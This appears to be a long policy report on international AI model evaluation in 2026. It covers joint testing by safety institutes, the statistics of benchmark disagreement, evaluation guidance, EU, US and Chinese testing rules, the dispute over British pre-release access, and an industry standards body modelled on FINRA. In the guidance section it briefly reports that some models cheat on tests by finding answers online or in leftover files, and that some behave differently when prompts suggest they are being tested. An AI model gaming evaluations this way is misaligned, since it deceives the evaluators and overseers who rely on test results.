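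Singapore and South Korea followed up in 2026 with a test of how agents handle confidential data in routine office work. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* that the two institutes shared the scenarios but built their testing systems separately, to see whether this affected the findings. They also graded correctness and safety separately. An agent that never sent an email, for example, got no credit for keeping secrets out of it, and the researchers counted how often this happened. This largely prevents incompetent agents from looking safe. None of the three agents completed every scenario correctly and safely.

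### How 200 questions can produce opposite verdicts

Suppose two institutes each test the same model on 200 questions. Each institute draws its questions at random from the same large pool, so the samples are independent. The model answers 92 questions correctly (46%) at one institute and 108 (54%) at the other.

The standard error shows how much a score typically varies from one random sample to another. For a score *p* on *n* questions, it is

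√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

The standard error for 54% is the same. The gap between the two scores is less certain than either score, because both of them vary:

√(3.5² + 3.5²) ≈ 5 percentage points

The 8-point gap is therefore about 1.6 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 11% of the time. Researchers usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they rule out chance.

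If a government restricted any model that scores 50% or more, the institute that found 54% would report that the model is over the threshold, and the institute that found 46% would report that it is under. Each score has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the first result is compatible with 47% to 61% and the second with 39% to 53%. Both ranges include 50%. If the model's true score is exactly 50%, the two institutes will reach opposite verdicts about half the time, even if both do everything right. A sensible rule would allow a third verdict, "too close to call", that leads to more testing.

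More questions would help if chance were the only problem. With 2,000 questions each, the standard error of the gap would fall to about 1.6 points, and chance could hardly explain a difference of 8 points.

The calculation is different if both institutes use the same 200 questions, as they might with a public benchmark, because they can compare the answers one by one. Suppose the model got 90 questions right in both laboratories, 2 right only in the first and 18 right only in the second. The scores are still 46% and 54%. If only chance were at work, the 20 questions it got right in just one laboratory should split roughly evenly between the two, and a split at least as lopsided as 18 to 2 would happen about once in 2,500 times. The institutes should then look for a difference in their methods.

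A model may also answer the same question differently each time. In the hacking tests, Model F had mixed results on 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles, solving each on some of its ten attempts and failing on others. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) show that statistical models can separate this variation from differences in question difficulty. NIST reports results for 22 frontier AI models on three benchmarks and finds that this approach often measures uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

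Asking more questions does not remove differences caused by elicitation. Suppose the whole gap arose because the second institute wrote better prompts. With 20,000 questions each, the standard error of each score would shrink to about a third of a point. Each institute would then be almost certain of its answer, but their scores would still fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Something similar happened in the pilot, where the British and American scores on SQuAD2.0 were 9.4 points apart, with reported errors of only 0.4 and 0.3. If the threshold had been 80, the two teams would have disagreed however many questions they asked.

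To resolve a disagreement like that, the institutes have to agree on what to measure. When a test measures a dangerous ability, the higher score is usually more relevant, since a determined attacker would also write good prompts. But an evaluator who keeps rewriting a prompt until the model does well may only have found wording that suits those particular questions, and the score would then be too high.

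### The agreed principles of February 2026

CAISI hosted the Network's members in San Diego in December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. In February the members published a statement based partly on their discussions there. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of agreement.

Evaluators should decide why they are running a test before they start, then choose whether to measure a model's best or typical performance. They should check their results for faults, for example by reading transcripts, and include estimates of uncertainty. They should describe each evaluation in enough detail for others to repeat it, and make the main findings understandable to policymakers. Evaluators should also make tests realistic and consider different languages and cultures.

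These principles are sensible, and several of them address problems that the joint exercises had found. But they would not have settled the disagreement over SQuAD2.0, because all three teams could have followed them and still reported 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7. The members left five more difficult questions open:

- whether an evaluation needs a risk model, meaning an account of how the thing it measures could lead to harm
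- what evaluators should do first when time and money are short
- how much to publish when the details of a test could help someone misuse a model
- how far report templates should vary
- how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and safeguards, as opposed to the model alone

The British and American governments presented the statement differently. The British title announces an "international consensus", while NIST calls it preliminary and adds that it reflects much of CAISI's own work. According to NIST, CAISI takes part in the Network to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Those aims go well beyond technical advice on error bars, and they would make it harder to persuade governments outside the Network to adopt the guidance.

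### The guidance of July 2026

In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed their first detailed guidance, *Best Practice*. It is for third-party evaluators, who test models that other organizations have developed, and it covers automated evaluations, in which software or another AI model marks the responses. It assumes the evaluator is using an existing test rather than writing a new one.

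The evaluator starts by writing down the purpose of the test and what it should measure, for example the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. The evaluator then looks for a benchmark that measures this, and checks individual questions before trusting its title. A benchmark is of little use if every good model gets nearly full marks. It can also mislead if the model saw the questions during training.

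The evaluator then writes a protocol that covers the choice of questions, the prompts, the settings and the scoring. When comparing models, the evaluator should always score their responses in the same way. The prompts can differ, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. Identical prompts could make the comparison less fair if the aim is to measure each model's best performance.

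This freedom lets evaluators tune a prompt until the score looks impressive. To prevent that, the guidance recommends splitting the questions into three non-overlapping sets: a handful for exploring, 70–80% for improving the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score only. The members call mixing these sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

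The split makes the final score less precise when the test is small. With 200 questions, the score would rest on 40 to 60 of them, and its standard error would be 6 to 8 percentage points instead of the 3.5 with all 200. The institutes could then conclude almost nothing from the gap between 46% and 54%. The guidance calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions matters more. Small benchmarks may be unsuitable for this much tuning.

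Evaluators also have to report how they combine several attempts at one question. A model that solves a task 30% of the time has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 0.97). The 97% figure is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying, and the 30% figure is more relevant if a customer needs the right answer the first time.

Evaluators should also record settings such as the model's reasoning effort, the company hosting it and whether its safeguards were on. They should keep the full logs, the model version and the exact version of the test code. When an AI model grades the results, they should check a representative sample of its grades against human ones.

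Much of the advice on debugging would be familiar to the teams that ran the joint exercises. Evaluators should try a few questions before launching a full run and read the transcripts, especially of failures. Some models cheat, for instance by finding the answers online or in a file left in the test environment. Others behave differently when the prompt suggests they are being tested. A hosting company may run a weaker version of a model than the developer did, so evaluators should investigate if their scores differ greatly from published ones.

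### What the guidance leaves out

The members chose a fairly narrow subject for their first guidance. It does not cover:

- how to build a new evaluation
- agents, except that many of the same practices apply to them
- attempts to break through a model's safeguards
- specialist tasks that need an expert to judge the result
- propensities, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something compared with, say, an internet search
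- open-world evaluations, a newer approach
- how to interpret the results

Leaving out interpretation makes agreement easier, as it did for drug and chemical guidelines. The guidance's other omissions matter more. For example, it refers evaluators elsewhere for advice on agents, which are what AISI's simulated company networks test. Governments worry more about agents' hacking than about scores on science quizzes.

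For more detail on most of the subjects that the guidance does cover, evaluators have to turn to NIST AI 800-2, an American document on automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft until 31 March 2026 and described its adoption as voluntary. In July the Network was still citing that initial draft. Reusing it saved work and probably made it easier to get American agreement. But the United States could revise the draft without asking the other members, who would then have to follow the changes or rely on an outdated text.

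The United States is also developing a different approach. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that in August 2026 NIST published a draft framework to help organizations build their own evaluations "rather than relying on one-size-fits-all tests". A hospital and a bank may well need different tests, but results become harder to compare as organizations design more of their own.

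Some members have published their own answers to the open questions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes these answers. Canada argues for publishing as much as possible while withholding hazardous details, such as data on biological weapons or methods for breaking safeguards. France advises evaluators with few resources to ask first what decision the test will inform and what result would change it. Singapore has written about testing whole systems. These papers are useful, but each gives the views of only one institute.

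### How far this is a test guideline

Unlike a drug guideline, the Network's guidance does not prescribe the details of a test. It does not name a benchmark, set a minimum number of questions or fix a prompt or temperature. Two institutes could follow it carefully and still report scores of 46% and 54%, but they would have the logs and settings they needed to find out why. In the pilot, the teams had to share code and logs to find the fault in Singapore's maths score, and the guidance would make such investigations routine.

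It is therefore more like the OECD's Good Laboratory Practice than the OECD's test methods. Governments check whether chemical laboratories follow those rules, but nobody is responsible for checking AI evaluators. The joint exercises let the institutes examine each other's work, although no institute could pass or fail.

There may be good reasons not to standardize the methods yet. If the Network had prescribed the best prompts of 2024, evaluators would now be using them on models that need different ones. ICH can spend five years revising a guideline because laboratory rats change little in that time. For AI, the Network could perhaps standardize a small set of reference tests and replace them every few months. Each institute would run them on the same model to check that its equipment and graders still give similar results. Institutes could then use whatever elicitation methods they liked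 for their other tests.

The guidance is voluntary for evaluators, and members face no deadline for adopting it and no penalty if they do not. It could still gain some force through other rules. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and a developer might cite the Network's guidance to show that its own are. Companies also seem to read the Network's work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry group, links to the report on the second joint exercise, but this does not show that companies have changed how they test their models.

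The members also haven't promised to accept each other's results. If Singapore tests a model according to the shared guidance, Japan can still repeat the whole test or ignore the result. The exercises have also avoided the hardest part of relying on a foreign institute, which is access to a company's secrets. The first two exercises and the hacking tests used models that anyone could download. One of the agents in the third exercise was a closed model, but the institutes did not report testing any model before its release or with its safeguards removed by the developer. The FDA and European inspectors spent years on the confidentiality rules for sharing company secrets.

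The Network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents. Members will have less published work to draw on than they had for question-and-answer tests. Judging by the third exercise, they will first have to agree on what counts as a pass.

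## Rival governments and AI test rules in 2026

The Network's guidance helps evaluators run a test properly, but each government still decides which models need testing, who may test them before release and what happens after a bad result. In 2026 the European Union, the United States and China answered these questions very differently. Britain had strong government testers but relied on American companies for models to test, and in September the White House briefly asked those companies to withhold them.

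### Europe's law and its missing standards

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets broad requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring people for credit. For example, a system has to be suitably accurate and robust, and people have to be able to oversee it. Lawmakers left details such as how accurate a system must be, and how to measure its accuracy, to CEN and CENELEC. These are two private bodies in which experts from national standards organizations write European standards.

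These standards are voluntary, but once the European Commission accepts one and lists it in the EU's official journal, regulators must presume that a company following it complies with the matching part of the law. The EU calls these harmonised standards because they replace the separate standards of its member countries, and it has long used them for products such as toys and lifts. Without them, a company has to work out for itself what the Act requires, and the regulator may disagree.

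In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards on ten subjects by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline. The Commission made its request more than a year before the Act was final, so the committees began writing standards for a law that was still changing. They also work by consensus, and many of their experts are volunteers with other jobs. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work by letting small groups finish the most delayed drafts and by allowing standards to be published without the final vote. Some experts objected that this weakened the consensus process.

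The committees could have saved time by adopting existing international standards, but these define risk differently from the AI Act. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body for electrical standards had already published a guide to AI risk and a standard for managing AI within an organization. Both build on ISO's general definition of risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where the objectives are the organization's own and the effect can be good or bad. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and the relevant harm is to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

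Suppose a bank's credit-scoring system wrongly turns down 2% of applicants from one district. Under the ISO approach, the bank could weigh likely complaints and lost customers against the system's savings and decide that the risk is tolerable. ISO's management standard requires the bank to assess the effects on applicants, but the bank largely decides how much weight to give them. Under the AI Act, the system's developer must reduce the harm to applicants as far as is technically feasible, even if the bank would profit without the change. A company could therefore hold an ISO certificate and still violate the Act.

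ISO's own standards and guides define risk in different ways. Its guide for writing product safety standards defines risk in almost the same words as the AI Act, and makers of medical devices have used that definition for years. The ISO AI committee's definition differs from the Act's because the committee followed ISO's tradition of management standards, while the EU wrote the Act as a product safety law.

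The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until the standards were ready, with a final date by which they would apply regardless. The European Parliament and the member governments preferred fixed dates, and in May 2026 they agreed on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. These dates postponed the rules by 16 and 12 months respectively. Fixed dates were probably the better choice. If the rules could not start until the standards were ready, a company that disliked them could have delayed them by prolonging arguments in the drafting committee.

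The postponement does not cover general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which have separate rules. Their developers have had obligations since August 2025, and developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them and report serious incidents. A code of practice fills in the details until standards exist. Since August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to demand access to a general-purpose model, evaluate it and fine the developer. Neither AISI nor CAISI has a comparable legal power. The Commission's power is useful mainly for models on sale in Europe, and much less so for models not yet released there.

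### American testing and CAISSI's troubles

In the United States, testing before release is officially voluntary. Under President Biden, leading companies agreed to share details of their models with a new centre in the Commerce Department, now called CAISI. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary framework for giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice. That seems fair, since a company that has seen the government force a rival to withdraw a product is unlikely to refuse a voluntary test.

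CAISSI stands for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, CAISSI's parent institute, has been acting director since.

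The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Its parent institute kept publishing advice on methods, so other governments could still learn how the Americans thought a model should be tested, but they no longer saw the results of the centre's tests.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that closer ties could bring the centre more attention and money, both of which it needs. The officials were anonymous, and their account is not evidence that anyone has changed a finding. But an informal arrangement makes interference harder to detect, and foreign testers would have good reason to ask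 who sees CAISSI's reports before they do.

Requirements for AI companies have also shifted. In September Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but the administration did not explain how it would check compliance. On 9 October the president's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

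### China's tests and its separate organization

China has the most specific test rules of the three. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has to register it with the internet regulator. In 2024, TC260, a national committee for cybersecurity standards, published requirements for how to test these chatbots. A version of those requirements became a national standard in 2025.

The company first builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. It then draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company also needs a set of questions the model should refuse and a set it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

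These rules combine a test guideline with an acceptance threshold, which the Network's members have not attempted. But they would be hard to share with other countries. The first group of risks is about content that violates "core socialist values". Nearly all of the questions concern what a chatbot writes, so a model could pass easily and still be able to break into a company's computer systems.

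Other Chinese bodies work on dangerous capabilities. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, evaluates frontier models for risks such as hacking and help with biological weapons. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to AI institutes abroad. It is a coalition of existing organizations without a single government laboratory like AISI's, so it is less clear whom a foreign institute would ask to repeat a test.

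China belongs to ICH but not to the Network, and it is building its own organization. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China presents the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI and keep a few American companies from dominating it. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". A country that cannot buy advanced chips may see shared safety tests, whatever they measure, as another way to keep it behind.

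Even without an agreement, foreign institutes can test many Chinese models, because Chinese companies often publish them for anyone to download. In September 2025, the American centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without needing Beijing's permission. Chinese and British testers can't test the leading American models this way, because the companies keep them on their own servers.

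### The dispute over British access

Companies had usually agreed to let Britain's AISI test leading models before release, but early in September 2026 Anthropic declined to give it a new model. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that some in Britain feared Washington alone would review frontier models. Concern was also growing about how little the US administration had disclosed about its own testing framework.

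On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get these models either, the second time in a month that it had missed out on a new Anthropic model. Two days after the release, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.

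*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives the official explanation. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners, and that it had the same policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". The model Anthropic had held back, Mythos 5.1, at first went only to a set of American organizations. Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad.

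The security argument has some merit. If a new model can find unknown weaknesses in government networks, it makes sense to fix them before more people have the model. The White House was already weighing such risks after a series of incidents, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). But this supports only a short delay, and AISI is the official tester of a close ally that shares intelligence with the United States. The other reason, that the companies are American, is unrelated to security and would justify a delay of any length.

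The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision, so companies could again give Britain early access. Reuters, in a story carried by The Straits Times, interpreted this as a softer American stance on international safety work. Neither the administration nor the companies had responded to Reuters' questions, and the Reuters story mentions no published commitment that would prevent this administration or a future one from making the request again.

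AISI has since published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their cyber safeguards switched off, which means OpenAI gave AISI much deeper access than an ordinary customer gets. The publication date, 1 December, does not show whether AISI ran the tests before the release.

### What control over access means for testers

The damage that a government can do by withholding a model depends on what kind of access the testers lose.

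| Kind of access | What testers can learn | Whose permission they need |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use after release | What customers can get the model to do | Usually nobody's, if it is on sale in their country |
| Use before release | The same, while the developer can still fix problems | The developer's |
| Use with safeguards off | What the model could do if someone got around its safeguards | The developer's |
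| A model they can download | Nearly all of this, on their own computers | Nobody's, but only after publication |

AISI could buy access to Opus 5.5 like anyone else once it was on sale, but not to Mythos 5.1 while Anthropic was offering that model only to American organizations. Because of the September request, AISI in practice also needed the White House's permission for the second and third kinds of access.

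Even a review that only delays access can make foreign tests much less useful. Suppose a developer has a model ready 30 days before release, and AISI needs 21 days to test it. If AISI starts at once, it finishes with nine days left for the developer to fix any problems. If an American review comes first and takes 20 days, AISI has ten days left and cannot finish before the release. If the review takes all 30 days, AISI starts on the day of the release, when customers can already use any dangerous ability the model has.

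Britain could rely on an American review if it could see the results and trust the methods. But by September, CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on individual systems. European drug inspectors, by contrast, received the FDA's reports with trade secrets removed. During the weeks of the White House's request, AISI risked having neither the model nor a published American evaluation of it.

Drug regulators can also keep a medicine off the market until they are satisfied, which gives foreign companies a strong reason to cooperate. AISI cannot keep an AI model off the market. A British law that made testing a condition of sale would give companies a reason to resist a request like Washington's, but they might also release models later in Britain, or not at all. The EU is in a better position to insist on testing because its market is much larger.

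Other governments could copy the American policy. Britain could demand to review models from London-based Google DeepMind before the Americans see them, and France could demand the same for Mistral's. If every government insisted on testing its own companies' models first, joint tests before release would become almost impossible. The institutes could still compare methods on models that anyone can download, as they have mostly done so far, but governments are more worried about closed frontier models.

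Two days after the Telegraph's report, Britain and Canada renewed an AI security agreement first made in 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises regular exchanges about evaluation methods and risks, with sensitive reports sent through intelligence channels. The two governments will also explore exchanging staff and coordinating their evaluations. They want standards that allow "recognition" of good security practices, which falls well short of accepting each other's test results. The partnership could spare Canada from repeating a British test, but it does not help either country get a model that the US government wants to withhold.

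### Four attempts at a wider agreement

Between September and November 2026, governments issued two joint statements on frontier AI, the United States and China held talks, and Britain made a proposal for 2027.

| | September call | US–China talks | Paris Declaration | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who agreed | 21 countries and the European Commission | The US and China | 9 governments and 9 companies | Nobody yet |
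| Who is missing | US, China, UK, France, Japan, India | Every other country | US, China, Germany, European Commission, Google | Open, but the G20 includes the US and China |
| Test methods | Common standards | None announced | Common framework, reporting format and repository | AISI to propose standards |
| Access for testers | "Sufficient access" for qualified evaluators | None announced | Where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Independent checks on developers |
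| Incident reports | Shared reporting of serious incidents | Notification of national security incidents | Common categories and faster sharing | Quick reports from developers |
| Thresholds | States meet when models cross them, but no levels set | None announced | Left to national authorities | None proposed |

The September call, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), makes the strongest demands. It asks companies to accept independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release, and governments to coordinate their standards and help every region get access to trusted evaluation. It also suggests that UN members explore a new institution that could set standards and verify compliance.

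*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts 21 countries among the signatories. The Finnish text from a day earlier lists leaders from 20 and invites others to join. Five of the Network's ten members signed: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU, through the Commission. None of the signatories is home to a company that makes the most capable models. ICH's founders controlled nearly all of the market they wrote rules for, but these governments were mostly asking for tests of other countries' products. The signatories could still require the tests as a condition of sale, and the EU already has some of the legal power to do so.

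The Paris Declaration, which governments and companies signed on 9 November, involves the companies that make the models more directly. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and six others as signatories. Britain, France and Japan signed it but had not signed the September call. Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed both. Germany, the European Commission, Australia, Singapore and Kenya signed only the September call.

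The wording on access is much weaker with companies among the signatories. The call for mandatory testing is gone, and developers instead commit to support evaluation by qualified outsiders where appropriate and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could probably cite that phrase if the White House again asked it to keep a model from AISI, since an understanding with Washington is also an existing arrangement.

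The Declaration is more useful on methods. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test tools and results. They also recognized that the Network could help make results comparable. If the signatories keep these commitments, outsiders will be able to see where two evaluators disagree and look into why. But they set no deadline, and each signatory can decide which findings are sensitive. Developers also promised to build ways to shut down their models, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

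### What the United States and China are discussing

In September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng held a dialogue on AI in New York. According to Roytburg, Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that after the presidents' summit that week, the United States announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for such incidents.

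The two presidents described their positions quite differently in public, but neither man's statements committed anyone to a test. Trump told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Before the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave matters as they were, and that China wanted the same. Hours later Xi, standing next to Trump, said that AI should always be "under human control".

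An incident channel is much easier to agree on than joint testing because each side decides what to report and neither has to show the other an unreleased model. Both also benefit if a warning keeps one side from mistaking an AI accident for a deliberate attack. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed the Security Council that week, he suggested that governments first make small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify them, and then set up a global alert system. Washington's approach instead starts with warnings and leaves verification for later, if it happens at all.

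Incident reports could eventually contribute to shared tests. If both countries learned that a model had escaped from a similar test environment, their evaluators would have a concrete case to study, much as drug regulators made progress on animal studies by examining the same past cases. For this to work, the reports would have to include technical details, which each government has good reason to withhold from a military rival.

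### Britain's proposal for the G20

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed that its members agree on a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
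- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Nearly any government could endorse the first and last aims. The third matters most for testing, and Burnham went further when he spoke to a parliamentary committee that day. The House of Commons Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records him suggesting that the experts could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs". Experts inside a company could see models during training and internal use, long before a test that begins just ahead of release. But this would require even more access than the White House had asked companies to withhold in September. The companies' home government would also want a say in who the experts were.

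Burnham was responding partly to a letter from AISI, which warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, although it called this highly uncertain. He offered other countries AISI's help and said the institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20's meeting in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) notes that the Compact is still only a proposal. Its four guardrails contain no test method or threshold, so AISI's standards will show whether Britain has a test in mind or mainly a set of principles.

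Britain has also decided to seek an international agreement before introducing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This avoids writing a law that might soon conflict with the Compact. But Britain will be asking other governments to support independent checks that its own law does not yet require, and in the meantime AISI will still depend on the companies' goodwill.

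In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published by the British think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but that it needs the support of the United States and China. This is at least possible because both countries belong to the G20. The group also includes the EU, India and Japan, so it covers most of the governments missing from the September call and the Paris Declaration.

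The G20 works by consensus, however, so either power can keep a sentence out of the final text. Human control should be fairly easy to include, since Xi already uses almost the same words as Burnham. Incident reporting also has a chance, because Washington proposed it to Beijing and now expects it of its own developers. Access for foreign testers will be much harder. The United States would have to promise not to repeat its September request, and China would have to accept outside experts in its laboratories or explain why only American companies should admit them.

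## The plan by AI companies for their own standards authority

While governments argued over access to AI models in 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own body to set standards for testing the models. They based the plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. The companies originally wanted a federal supervisor too, but the version they were discussing by September had none.

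### From a supervised body to a private one

Google proposed a FINRA-style body in a framework it published in June. The idea attracted much more attention in July, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, took it up in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He called for an American standards body that the federal government would oversee and industry would mostly fund. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before release in the United States. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported praise from OpenAI's Sam Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Elon Musk, a longtime rival.

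Days later Bloomberg reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had helped develop a similar proposal. According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), Bessent's regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA. The White House drafted an executive order on a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, it stalled because Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

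On 24 September The Information reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. The new body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The companies had not decided whether it should also test models itself, as CAISSI already does. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. As of early December, they do not appear to have launched it.

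The White House has meanwhile settled for a looser, voluntary accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, signed it with President Trump on 29 September, and that he called it "morally binding". In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors' work has no deadline. The companies will probably have to choose auditors before the Standards Authority exists to certify any. Zuckerberg and Huang oppose a new regulator but signed the accord, perhaps because it holds each company only to its own internal standards.

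### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses the people who work for them, watches trading for manipulation and resolves disputes. Its rules have the force of law. A broker can appeal a decision to the SEC and then to a federal court, and the SEC can add to FINRA's rules or delete them. Most brokers cannot do business without belonging to FINRA, so expulsion can close a firm.

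| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Members' fees | Mostly industry | Not reported |
| Board | 12 public governors, 10 from industry | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Leadership under discussion |
| Test design | Writes rules and examines firms | With the developers at first, later on its own | Sets standards for outside testers, may also test |
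| Power to block | Can expel a firm, subject to SEC review | None at first, later a required pass | Not set out |
| Government supervision | SEC | Federal oversight | None |

FINRA's record is disputed, and its critics make opposite complaints. Some worry that it is too close to industry. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe a concern about "composition drift", in which public governors acquire conflicts of interest and the board's priorities shift as a result. The public majority is thin enough that if two of the 12 public governors came to share industry's view, industry would win a vote by 12 to 10.

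The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more concerned that FINRA has turned into an arm of government. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted the stock exchanges to regulate themselves while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door". Self-regulation left gaps, so in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over the rules and disciplinary decisions of self-regulatory bodies. More recently, at an early stage of a case brought by the broker Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

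That ruling matters for AI because a body that could block a model would have similar power over its developer. American courts allow private organizations to help regulate, but generally expect public officials to have the final say over coercive decisions. Each added review makes the body more accountable but slower, and speed is one of the main reasons for having a private body.

### What changes without a supervisor

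Under Thomas's design, a federal supervisor would approve the industry body's rules and budget, hear appeals, and punish the body if it failed to enforce its own rules. The supervisor could also demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write one itself if the body's response was inadequate. Thomas expects that without such pressure, an industry body would write one set of rules that satisfied the law and then stop. The Standards Authority would have even less reason to continue, since no law would require it to write any rules.

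The Standards Authority would also have trouble enforcing its standards. A broker that quits FINRA loses its business, but an AI company that quit the Standards Authority might lose only some goodwill. It could also withdraw its funding, which would remove a third of the budget if the three founders shared the costs equally. Customers, insurers or government buyers could discourage companies from leaving by insisting on certified models, but none of them is required to do so.

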